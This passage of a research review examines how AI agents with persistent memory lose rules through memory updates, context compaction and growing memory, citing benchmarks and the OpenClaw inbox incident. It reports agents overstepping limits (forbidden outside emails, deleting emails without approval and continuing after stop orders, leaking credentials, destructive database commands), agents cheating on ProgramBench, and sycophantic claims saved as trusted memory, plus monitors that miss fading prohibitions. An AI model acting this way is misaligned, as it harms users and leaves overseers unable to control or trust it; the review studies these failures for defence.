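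The table also raises doubts about SAGE's order of decisions, which treats the closest facts as redundant and merges slightly less close ones. In this sample, the facts that needed merging were closer on average than the duplicates. This is a reason to test the gate on contradictions, but it doesn't prove that the gate fails, because the sample is small and SAGE scores a candidate against the whole store rather than one fact.

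Embeddings contain some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that match text with images, adding "not" shifts a text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction. The usual similarity score captures that shift poorly. To correct this, Cao gives more weight to the parts of an embedding that best distinguish negations from paraphrases, which substantially improved the recognition of negation. Cao applies these weights only to tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on the topic.

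None of these studies tested company rules, so it is only a plausible inference that "Never email anyone outside the company" would lie close to "You may email anyone outside the company". Better handling of negation would solve only part of the problem. A gate that reliably detected contradictions would flag both the compliance officer's amendment and a forged one. It might still miss "Northgate is part of the team", which contradicts the email rule only if it changes who counts as outside the company.

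### Should the newer or the older memory win?

Some systems also check for conflicts directly. *FadeMem* (2026) uses similarity only to select which memories to compare. A language model then labels each pair as compatible, contradictory, or a case where one statement covers the other. If two memories contradict each other, the newer one weakens the older one, and the reduction grows with the age gap up to a limit. A rule from the agent's first day would therefore lose more strength than a note from last week. When one statement is more general, it absorbs the specific one and a model compresses the details it classifies as redundant, which could erase an exception to a rule.

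*Belief Memory* (2026) attaches a probability to each conclusion. If a new observation gives a different value for the same attribute, the system cuts the old value's probability to 0.25 and keeps that value as a historical version. New conclusions start between 0.7 and 0.9, so one observation can make the new value more probable than the old one. If that observation was noise, keeping the old version at least makes the mistake easier to reverse.

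*PreCoMem* (2026) prompts a model to distinguish corrections from updates. In a correction, the old memory was wrong, so the system reduces its weight. In an update, the memory was true but the situation changed, for example because the user moved house, so the system archives it and creates a new one. The distinction is useful for facts, but in both cases the system accepts the new statement as true. If an email from Northgate falsely announced that the company had lifted its email ban, the model would need the option to reject the new claim and keep the old rule.

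Bering (2026), in *ZenBrain*, takes the opposite approach and makes old memories harder to change. The design gives each memory a lock score:

$$L = 0.3\,\frac{\log_2(1+a)}{\log_2 11} + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,\min\left(\frac{d}{365},\,1\right) + 0.2\,k$$

Here *a* is how often the agent has used the memory, counted up to 10, *c* is its confidence from 0 to 1, and *d* is its age in days. The value of *k* is 1 for core memories, such as facts about the user's identity, and 0 for others. An update may overwrite the memory only if its prediction error, a measure of how different the new content is, satisfies

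$$\mathrm{PE} > 0.5 + 0.3\,L\,\big(1 + 0.1\log_2(1+d)\big)$$

For a core memory with full confidence and ten uses, the prediction error must exceed 0.74 for an update to pass on the first day. From day 239 this threshold is at least 1, the largest possible prediction error, so no update can pass. This protects a rule against casual rewriting, but it would also prevent the compliance officer from amending it.

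The measure of prediction error makes this worse. Before small adjustments, it is the Jaccard distance, the share of all the elements in two texts that appear in only one of them. If the elements are words, adding "except partner firms" to "Never email anyone outside the company" gives a distance of 0.33, because the two versions share six of nine words. That is below the minimum requirement of 0.5, so the lock would reject the amendment even on the first day. "Staff may write to Northgate" shares no words with the ban, so its distance is 1, and it could overwrite the ban at any time before the requirement reached 1.

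The lock currently blocks nothing. Bering acknowledges in the corrected version of the paper, published after an audit, that no code in the production system writes the lock records the gate is supposed to read. Bering also hasn't tested whether the lock would resist attacks that plant false memories.

### How well six systems handle updates

Ding and Wu built a test, MemProbe, that includes both updates an agent should accept and ones it should reject. They adapted four experimental designs from the psychology of memory:

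- Interference tests whether a similar, competing fact displaces the right one.
- Misinformation tests whether the system discounts unreliable sources, such as an outdated tool output.
- Consolidation strength tests whether a fact the agent has seen confirmed many times resists weak challenges better than one it has seen once.
- The reconsolidation window tests whether recalling an old fact just before new evidence arrives makes the system too ready to change it. Recalling a memory can briefly make it modifiable in animals and people.

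The test has 56 episodes and 224 questions. In one type of episode, a confirmed handover should change the agent's record of who owns a project, but a colleague's temporary help should not. Each system stored the sessions one by one, and the same language model then answered the questions using what that system retrieved. The table shows each system's accuracy, plasticity (accepting valid updates) and stability (keeping what should stay).

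| System | Accuracy | Plasticity | Stability | Questions about sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 88.4% | 91.1% | 85.7% | 64.5% |
| Cognee | 81.7% | 75.0% | 88.4% | 64.5% |
| LangMem | 65.2% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 46.8% |
| Graphiti | 62.5% | 58.9% | 66.1% | 41.9% |
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 54.5% | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 28.6% | 54.5% | 17.7% |

A-Mem came close to the 88.8% that the answering model scored when it read each whole episode. The other five systems did worse on episodes with valid updates than on episodes where nothing should have changed. A low stability score doesn't always mean a system accepted a false update, because the questions also cover where a claim came from and what the agent believed earlier.

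Memory systems with similar accuracy can have opposite weaknesses. Graphiti and LangMem were statistically indistinguishable in overall accuracy, but Graphiti was better at giving previous values (96% correct, against 68% for LangMem), and LangMem was better at giving current ones (80%, against 66% for Graphiti).

Even with the complete record, the answering model got only 66% of questions about sources right. Ding and Wu inspected every error on these questions to see how much the memory systems added to the problem. In six to nine cases per system, the model had the information but failed to use it. The number of cases where the retrieved memory no longer contained the source varied much more, from one for Cognee and two for A-Mem to 20 for Mem0. Systems that compressed their memories more lost more source information. An agent that remembers a policy but not who announced it can't later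 check whether that person had the authority to announce it.

The ranking on MemProbe doesn't hold on every benchmark. Bering compared two of the same systems on a benchmark of 500 questions and got the opposite order, with 47.2% for Mem0 and 35.4% for A-Mem. In that comparison, Mem0 stored text without using a model to extract facts, and A-Mem didn't rewrite linked notes. Mem0's poor result on MemProbe may therefore come largely from its extraction step, although the benchmarks differ in other ways.

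MemProbe is also small, and a system that did well on one of its four designs tended to do well on all of them, so the designs don't measure four separate abilities. When Ding and Wu had a weaker model answer from the same stored memories, A-Mem's accuracy fell to 72.8%, but the systems' ranking barely changed. The episodes concern facts such as deadlines and port numbers, not prohibitions.

### When a user's claim becomes a trusted memory

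A false update can cause harm even if it displaces nothing already in memory. Language models tend to agree with their users, a habit called sycophancy, and an agent with persistent memory may also record what it agreed to. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the result persistent sycophancy. In one of the paper's examples, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records this as a preference. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent writes one that tells the client to catalogue every item.

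The researchers ran their benchmark of 1,600 tasks with 16 models on two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. A user first makes a claim in a five-turn chat. The researchers then erase the conversation but keep the agent's notes, and ask three neutral questions in a new chat. New answers that still rely on the claim count as failures. The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't.

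Agents chose what to save, so some of this gap could reflect more persuasive claims or more agreeable models. But the gap was still 28.4 points when the researchers compared runs of the same task, and 25.3 points when they compared runs with the same model and framework.

The notes often gave claims more authority than users had given them. In 38.8% of runs, the agent turned a claim into a stable preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure. In 25.0% of runs, the note left out who had made the claim. Phrasing also affected what the agents saved. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that users presented as signed notes to remember, but only 23% of the same claims presented as opinions. This matches the earlier travel-planning tests, where invalid notes misled agents more often when the notes sounded authoritative.

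Newer models fail less often but still have the problem. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% with GPT-5.5 and 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. For the newest models from four families, the rate was 40.8% when the agent had saved the claim and 16.8% when it hadn't. Saved claims also affected answers to later questions from a different domain, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

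A similarity gate would probably do little to stop this. A user's unusual claim resembles nothing in the store, so SAGE would add it as new.

Mao and colleagues tested four remedies with one model, MiniMax-M3. On Hermes-Agent, when the user took back the claim in conversation, the failure rate on questions in the same domain fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. When the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, it fell to 30.3%. A strong instruction not to save such claims, given before the agent wrote anything, cut the share of claims it saved from 22.8% to 14.2% and the failure rate across all tasks from 35.3% to 29.3%. Judging by how much more often this model failed with a saved claim, the drop in saved claims can explain only about two of those six points. The instruction may also have made the agent write more carefully, since the remaining notes exaggerated the claims' authority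 less often.

Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified worked best on questions in the same domain, with a failure rate of 27.8%. But if an agent keeps its rules in the same store as its notes, this instruction would also lead it to give the compliance officer's ban no more weight than a user's passing opinion.

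## Does summarising an agent's history delete its rules?

A rule that enters an agent's memory unchanged can still disappear while the agent works. When a long task has nearly filled the context window, compaction replaces the older history with a summary. The summary often omits rules, and agents often break a rule once it is no longer in context.

### When and how compaction runs

Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent programs usually compact the history when it fills 90–95% of the window. The program asks a language model, normally the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far. It then discards the history, and the agent continues from the summary. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes a common variation that keeps the most recent messages word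 for word and summarises only the older ones. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that developers can also start compaction on request or at a chosen number of tokens, and can write their own instructions for the summary.

After compaction, a rule remains in view only if the summary repeats it or the program reloads it from somewhere else. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, puts a project's main instruction file back into the context after each compaction. But rules that apply only to certain files enter the history when the agent opens a matching file, so the summary replaces them with the rest of the history. Someone who writes both kinds of rule may not realise that compaction can remove the file-specific ones.

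Most summarising instructions focus on progress. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 sets of instructions from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. A ban on outside email, for example, doesn't help finish a delivery schedule, so it is easy to leave out of a short summary.

### What happens when the rule drops out

Chen's *Governance Decay*, the source of the office assistant example with the email ban, measures the consequences. In each test session, the agent reads a rule, works through a long series of harmless steps, and then receives a request that it could easily carry out but the rule forbids. The request includes all the information the agent needs, so missing information can't explain a refusal. A program then checks the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an address outside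 the company.

Chen ran nine such tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table shows the violation rates for three of the conditions.

| Model | No rule stated | Rule in view | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
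| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 of 27 episodes after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 when nobody had stated the rules. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden request look like a normal pending task. That may be right, but the difference could be due to chance. The overall increase in violations after compaction is much more certain. In a larger run on five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

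The increase was 50 points for company rules and 6 for trained norms. The email ban was among the worst affected, at 62 points. Compaction caused no violations of two of the four trained norms, those against disclosing a social security number and switching off audit logs. On the other two, agents ran a destructive command on a live database in three of 21 episodes and read a private security key in two. These numbers are small, but they show that a trained norm doesn't always make up for a missing rule.

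For five of the models, Chen had another language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these episodes come from runs in which Chen deliberately tried to get the summary to omit the rule. The 38% is well below 100% because agents don't always do what the rule forbids, even without the rule.

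### Does losing the rule cause the violations?

Summaries that keep the rule might also be better in other ways, and a long session might make an agent less careful whatever its summary contains. Chen checked both possibilities with GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens, which included the rule. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. Adding the rule to that summary and changing nothing else reduced the rate to zero, so the missing rule must have caused the violations. The full history was short, however, so this test can't show what happens in very long contexts.

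Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. This test used only the five company rules, and each violation rate in the table comes from 15 episodes.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, so its earlier apparent immunity to compaction came from the summaries it wrote for itself. Chen concludes that the summarising model, not the acting model, drives the failure. The table supports the slightly weaker claim that both matter, but the summariser matters more. Averaged over the three acting models, the rate of rule-breaking was 9% with GLM's summaries and 60% with DeepSeek's. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the acting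 model.

This is a problem for a company that carefully chooses the model that acts but has a cheaper one write the summaries. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced research papers about as well when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its summaries. A company could make that switch, see no change in the quality of the work, and never check whether the new summaries still contain its rules.

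### Where the rule was stated, and how often the program compacts

Chen also gave agents the same company rules in four ways. Compaction added no violations when a rule was in the system message, which the program did not summarise. It raised the violation rate by 50 points when a user had stated the rule, 45 when the rule was a memory entry, and 33 when it came from a tool.

The result for memory entries matters most for agents with persistent memory. When a search copies a note from the external store into the context window, the copy becomes part of the history, and the next compaction may remove it. The store still holds the original, but the agent won't see it until a later search finds it.

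The violation rate also depended on how the program compacted the history. It was 38% when the program kept only recent messages, 36% when it built summaries of summaries, and 26% when it wrote a single summary. There were no violations when it kept the beginning and end of the history and removed the middle, but only because the rule came first in these sessions. This method would have removed a rule that the compliance officer added halfway through.

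Shorter summaries lost more rules. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction had a larger effect, with violations reaching 78% after four rounds. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a dropped rule stays lost unless somebody states it again.

The problem also occurs outside Chen's own test program. With a summarising component from LangMem, a widely available toolkit, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 episodes. GLM broke it in 70%, though it had never done so after compaction in Chen's main test. A model's results with one program may therefore not hold for another.

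### What survives in long coding tasks

Chen set tight word limits and used short histories, which may exaggerate the damage. Salle and colleagues studied much longer tasks. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild from scratch a program that it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules: don't copy the program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Each compaction replaced the whole conversation, so the agent could still see the rules only if the summary repeated them.

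The summarising instructions included a request for constraints that should persist. Even so, on average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Some of this rise may come from a change in the mix of models, because models that compact more often would contribute more of the later summaries.

The problem did not show up in the agents' task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the program compacted their history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its own files, which show what it has built so far. It could not recover the rules this way because they were only in the conversation.

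A similar pattern appeared in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Users had given 269 instructions before a compaction, and the next summary left out 19% of them. The loss was 6.2% for descriptions of features to build, but 35.9% for instructions on how to work and 36.8% for limits on scope, such as not touching a certain file. The rates for single categories are rough because the sample is small, and a second judging model put the overall loss at 24.5%. The email ban is like a limit on scope, since nothing in a finished delivery schedule shows that the schedule must stay inside the company.

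Some of the ProgramBench agents also cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have caused them to start. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have contributed to the loss of the rules, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it. This doesn't contradict Chen's tests, because deleting a rule can only change the behaviour of an agent that would otherwise have followed it, and Chen's agents had obeyed the rule as long as they could see it.

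### How many rules get through?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the lowest survival rates in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They placed one user instruction at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, compacted the history, and checked whether the instruction was still there. On average, 17% of the instructions survived.

That average depends heavily on which methods it includes. Two methods that don't write summaries kept almost nothing, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material and the summarising instructions. Many of the histories were also artificial. In the hardest setting, each history joined about 128 separate chats, so a summariser might assume that an instruction from the first chat was out of date, even though the instruction said it applied for the rest of the session. But losses were also high in realistic material, where no method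 kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints from real software requests.

In the real sessions Salle and colleagues studied, 81% of instructions survived, far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests. Part of the gap arises because the 81% includes feature descriptions, which summaries rarely lose. But even limits on scope survived 63% of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from the models and programs, because Wang and colleagues tested mostly small or open models, while the real sessions came from Claude Code. A survival rate for compaction therefore means little unless the system is named.

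Users can make an instruction somewhat more likely to survive summarisation. When Wang and colleagues put "This is an important constraint" before an instruction, its survival rate rose from 9.1% to 22.0% with one summariser and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another. Instructions near the end of the history usually survived more often than those at the start, and repetition helped up to a point, but none of these measures made survival reliable.

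### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known real case involves Summer Yue's inbox. By Yue's account, compaction lost the instruction to delete nothing without approval. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue admitted to a "rookie mistake". The small test inbox hadn't triggered compaction, so weeks of successful use had never tested whether the instruction would survive it.

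The incident is well documented, but its cause is less certain. The explanation comes from Yue, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) notes. Accounts also differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the database entry describes only an attempt to delete them.

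Compaction also doesn't explain everything the agent did. Futurism's *Safety Last* describes screenshots in which the agent carried on after Yue had told it several times to stop. Those commands were new, and compaction leaves recent messages intact, according to OpenClaw's documentation. The lost instruction may explain why the agent started deleting, but something else must have made it continue. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" found in the agent's files, but wondered afterwards whether one had remained.

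Wang and colleagues re-enacted the situation with another model, gpt-oss-120b. They asked it to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. The program compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then told the agent to carry on, without giving permission to delete anything. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

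The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. Deletions violated it in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), almost the same rate as Chen's 38%. They also violated it in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%), so keeping the instruction greatly reduced the risk but did not remove it.

### A summary can also change a rule

When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. One summary they describe had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Even if someone repeats the original instruction, an agent that reads such a summary has two conflicting accounts of what the user wants.

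Min and Chen found the same kind of conflict when they examined 35 failed runs on AppWorld, the set of tasks with simulated phone apps. In 29 runs, the mistaken action carried out a specific item in the summary, and in 15 of those, the summary had changed the meaning of the user's request. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed the next step as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title on it.

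The context still contained the original request, word for word, when this happened. The 35 failures came from only ten task scenarios, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the failures show that checking whether the rule's text is still present would miss some cases. The office agent could see both the email ban and a summary that lists "send Northgate the revised schedule" as the next step, and follow the summary.

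### Prohibitions can fade without being deleted

An agent can also stop following a rule when its history has not been summarised. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a faulty web application under eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns of conversation, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against the rules.

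Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, but in only a third at turn 16 and a fifth at turn 25. Every report included the incident number, so anyone who monitored the agent by looking for that number would have concluded that it was still following its instructions.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. The results for single rules, which cover four of the twelve models, support the narrower claim that the rules that faded most were bans on things a model tends to do when writing a technical report. In Mistral, a ban on code blocks also weakened, but the bans on first-person language and on the word "however" held almost perfectly. Qwen 3.5 increasingly used bullet points, but also left out a required closing tag in more than half its reports. Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly all the rules at every length.

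Sending a requested document is a similar habit for an office assistant, so the email ban might fade in the same way. Gamage didn't test this and acknowledges that rules with real consequences may behave differently.

The fading has two plausible explanations. The rule may receive less of the model's attention as more text comes after it. The model may also copy its own earlier replies, which would favour requirements over prohibitions. A reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, and so does a reply that wrongly uses bullet points. A reply that correctly leaves out bullet points gives it nothing visible to imitate. Gamage favours the first explanation, but the experiment couldn't distinguish between them.

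### Will better models and longer windows solve the problem?

There are good reasons to expect improvement. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for the newer GPT-5.4 and only 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Longer context windows also reduce the number of compactions. The two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run with a limit of 160,000 tokens, but at most about twice with a limit of 380,000. All these models date from early 2026, so current ones may lose fewer rules.

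However, a model can become better at its tasks without becoming better at keeping rules in its summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar task scores, but GPT-5.4's summaries omitted more than three times as many rules. A developer who uses task scores to improve summaries won't be selecting for those that keep rules. Even Claude's summaries omitted about one rule in six, which is a high rate for prohibitions.

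Longer windows postpone compaction, but an agent that works for months will still reach it. If the office agent adds 20,000 tokens a day and its program compacts at 900,000, the first compaction comes after 45 days. Claude Code already supports windows of a million tokens, and according to Anthropic's documentation, compaction works the same way at that size.

A longer window can also make each compaction riskier, because the summary has more to cover. In Wang and colleagues' tests on histories of tool use, the best summarisers kept about 90% of instructions when compacting 10,000 tokens, but the rate fell as the history grew to 100,000. Compacting earlier would avoid this but add rounds, each of which could lose the rule. Compacting later leaves more time for a prohibition to fade, which happened in Gamage's trials in conversations that never grew much beyond 35,000 tokens, a small part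 of a modern window.

Changing the schedule therefore exchanges one risk for another. Better summarising models reduce the losses, but whether the rule stays in view still depends on the summary. Chen's result for the system message suggests that keeping the rule outside the text being summarised is more dependable. Pinning, a protection discussed later, does this for rules that arrive outside the system message.

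## Do agents become less safe as ordinary experience accumulates?

An agent that still has all its rules in memory can break them more often as the rest of its memory grows. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents with memories built up through everyday work behaved less safely than the same agents without them, even though most of what such work adds is accurate and no attacker planted it.

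A growing memory could make an agent less safe for three reasons. The agent may retrieve information that doesn't belong in its answer. The amount of text may draw the model's attention away from its rules. Or the agent may have learned a shortcut that worked before but skips a check it now needs.

### Why a rising count of violations proves little

Suppose the office agent sends one forbidden email in January and ten in June. Its memory grew during those months, but the company may also have taken on more outside projects, giving the agent more chances to break the ban. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the larger memory caused the increase.

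Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the problem in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They ran an agent on 1,867 emails from one Enron mailbox, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. Enron was approaching collapse, so the emails became more frequent and more sensitive. Violations accumulated for the agent with memory, but also for an agent without memory, whose violations can't be explained by past experience.

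### Testing the same requests against a growing memory

The remedy is to keep the test requests fixed and change only the memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They started with an empty memory and ran the agent through the first part of a stream of messages.
2. They froze the resulting memory as a read-only snapshot, so that testing couldn't add to it.
3. They put a fixed set of requests, called probes, to the agent with that snapshot.
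4. They put the same probes to the same model with no memory.

They then repeated this with a longer part of the stream, adding 200 interactions each time. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. If *U* is 1 for such a violation and 0 otherwise, the rate for memory design *a* after ℓ interactions is

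$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U_a(x, \ell)$$

where *T* is the set of probes, 40 in these tests. Suppose an agent gives 20 unsafe answers with its memory. If six of those probes also produce unsafe answers without memory, and two of the other answers contain nothing that matches a retrieved record, the rate is 12/40, or 0.30. The measure ignores probes on which memory made the answer safer, so it describes the harm memory does and not its net effect.

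The researchers tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on invented messages for a medical practice and a university registrar, about 4,000 for each. On the invented messages, the rate typically rose as the memory grew. It reached about 0.3 to 0.5 in designs that search broadly through a long history, but often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 in a design that favours recent messages. The Enron rates were lower but followed the same trend.

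In one of the researchers' examples, a diabetic patient asked about medication and the agent's reply included details from another diabetic patient's records. Summaries can also introduce errors. One agent processed emails offering one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, then summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have higher violation rates than those that retrieved the original text.

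The trend might have depended on the order of the messages, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled them, first in blocks of 50 and then individually. The rate still rose with the length of the history. Shuffling messages individually substantially lowered the rate for a memory organised as a tree, but across the designs as a whole, the memory's content mattered more than the order in which it arrived.

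The design with the lowest rates is safer because old material rarely reaches the model. It would therefore be a bad place to keep a standing rule. A ban on outside email set on the agent's first day, for example, would rarely reach the model either.

### How large is the effect?

Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose probes on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot run, so the rates of 0.3 to 0.5 don't predict how often an ordinary office agent will cause harm. Randomly chosen probes showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

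The language model that judged the answers also flagged too many violations. In an audit of 855 pairs of answers, it labelled 161 violations as memory-induced, but human annotators agreed with only 81 of those labels. They agreed with 62% of the labels for the medical practice and only 29% for the registrar. Among its errors, the judge sometimes counted it as a leak when the agent sent a student their own records.

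The researchers argue that such errors inflate the rates equally at every memory length and so can't create a trend. This is plausible for most of the errors, but a growing memory holds more of each student's own records, which gives the judge more chances to make that particular mistake.

The annotators' own labels are firmer evidence that memory does harm. Across the audited pairs, they found 83 unsafe answers without memory and 177 with it. Of the unsafe answers with memory, 62 disclosed confidential information, 64 exceeded the agent's authority, 40 contradicted established facts, policies or earlier commitments, and 16 were inappropriate in tone or incomplete. Some answers were counted in more than one category.

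About a third of the unsafe answers were privacy leaks, and most of the others didn't break a specific rule the agent had been given. One Enron case comes closer to the erosion of a stated rule. The agent retrieved an email saying that only legal and credit staff could use a certain database, then promised someone access without checking whether that person qualified.

### Predicting a violation before the agent answers

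A memory-induced violation requires unsuitable material in the retrieved records, so a program can look for that material before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and attributes in the request with those in each retrieved record. It also uses similarity scores, the age of the records and the number of sources. If it predicts a violation, the monitor can remove the suspicious records, have the model answer without memory, or send the request for checking.

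The monitor caught 97.0% of the violations for the medical practice and 98.4% for the registrar. Its F1 scores, which combine this catch rate (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct, were 0.692 and 0.573, which implies that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct. It still had better F1 scores than the six alternatives tested, two of which applied rules from American laws on medical and student privacy. But the labels came from the over-sensitive judge, so some of the violations it caught were probably not real.

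This kind of monitor works better for leaks than for forgotten rules. When the office agent's search misses the email ban, the monitor can't inspect the ban because it wasn't retrieved.

### When similar records crowd out the right one

Retrieval can fail in this way even when the memory loses nothing, as the functional forgetting in BabyAI showed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) calls this interference, and also uses the term for cases in which the model receives the right record but a similar one misleads it. The paper treats interference as one of four kinds of memory aging. In the other three, rewriting drops details, the agent answers with outdated values, or maintenance (such as changing the model that writes the notes) removes knowledge.

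Zhu and colleagues isolated interference by measuring accuracy on facts still in memory. They planted these facts in simulated histories of 50 sessions, along with similar facts about other people or projects. With a basic search over the raw history, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50. The drop was the same with GPT-4o-mini and the much newer GPT-6 Luna, because a better model can't use a record that the search doesn't return.

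The loss was only 3 points when GPT-6 Luna maintained its own notes and the program put all of them in the context. With the same design, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 points, and it had also dropped about three quarters of the planted facts from its notes. A stronger model therefore helped when it wrote the memory, but not when a separate search selected what went into its context.

These failures were hard to notice. With the basic search, GPT-4o-mini seldom said it didn't know, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The test required only a value, which discourages a model from admitting uncertainty. But when Zhu and colleagues requested complete pieces of work instead, most failed replies still looked finished, and only a minority included a request to the user for the missing information.

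Accuracy was also lower on those tasks than on direct questions. A request to write to "my gym", for example, requires the agent to remember which gym the user attends without being asked. Rules usually matter in the same indirect way. A colleague asks the office agent to send a schedule without asking about the policy on outside email. Zhu and colleagues measured factual accuracy, not whether agents followed safety rules. If the pattern holds for rules, an agent could state the ban correctly whenever an auditor asks about it and still fail to apply it during a task.

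### Does more text weaken a model's attention to safety?

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, whose agents read their memory directly from text files. Each of 20 probes involved a routine software task for which the agent had written itself instructions in an earlier session. Following those instructions exposed passwords or other credentials. The researchers kept the instructions the same and surrounded them with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless records of developers' work. They put unique strings in the credential files so that a program could detect any leak in the agent's reply, its files or its log of tool calls.

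Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 worsened most and Claude Opus 4.6 least. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 (two of 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 (six of 20) on SecLaw. No agent ever flagged the unsafe act.

The unsafe note didn't change, so the surrounding text must have made agents more likely to follow it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text diluted the model's attention to safety, and that reading so much about configuration files and services made handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the added records were both long and about closely related work. Adding 20,000 tokens of unrelated text instead, such as cooking recipes, would have helped distinguish them.

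Context length alone has no consistent effect on how often models refuse harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests with as many as 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell steeply from about 80%, and GPT-5's stayed high. A lower refusal rate didn't necessarily mean more harm, since at 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks.

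*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares experience with other text of the same length. The agents learned lessons from harmless tasks and retrieved three at each step. In the control condition, the researchers replaced the lessons with an equal length of additional system instructions. The table shows violation rates for a web-browsing agent given harmful requests.

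| Model | Before gaining experience | With retrieved lessons | Same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Almost all of the damage here clearly came from the lessons rather than the extra length. In simulated household tasks, the lessons again raised every model's rate, while the longer instructions changed it by no more than about three points. But three lessons are a short text, so these results don't rule out dilution in an agent that reads months of notes at once.

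### Lessons in how to act, but not when to refuse

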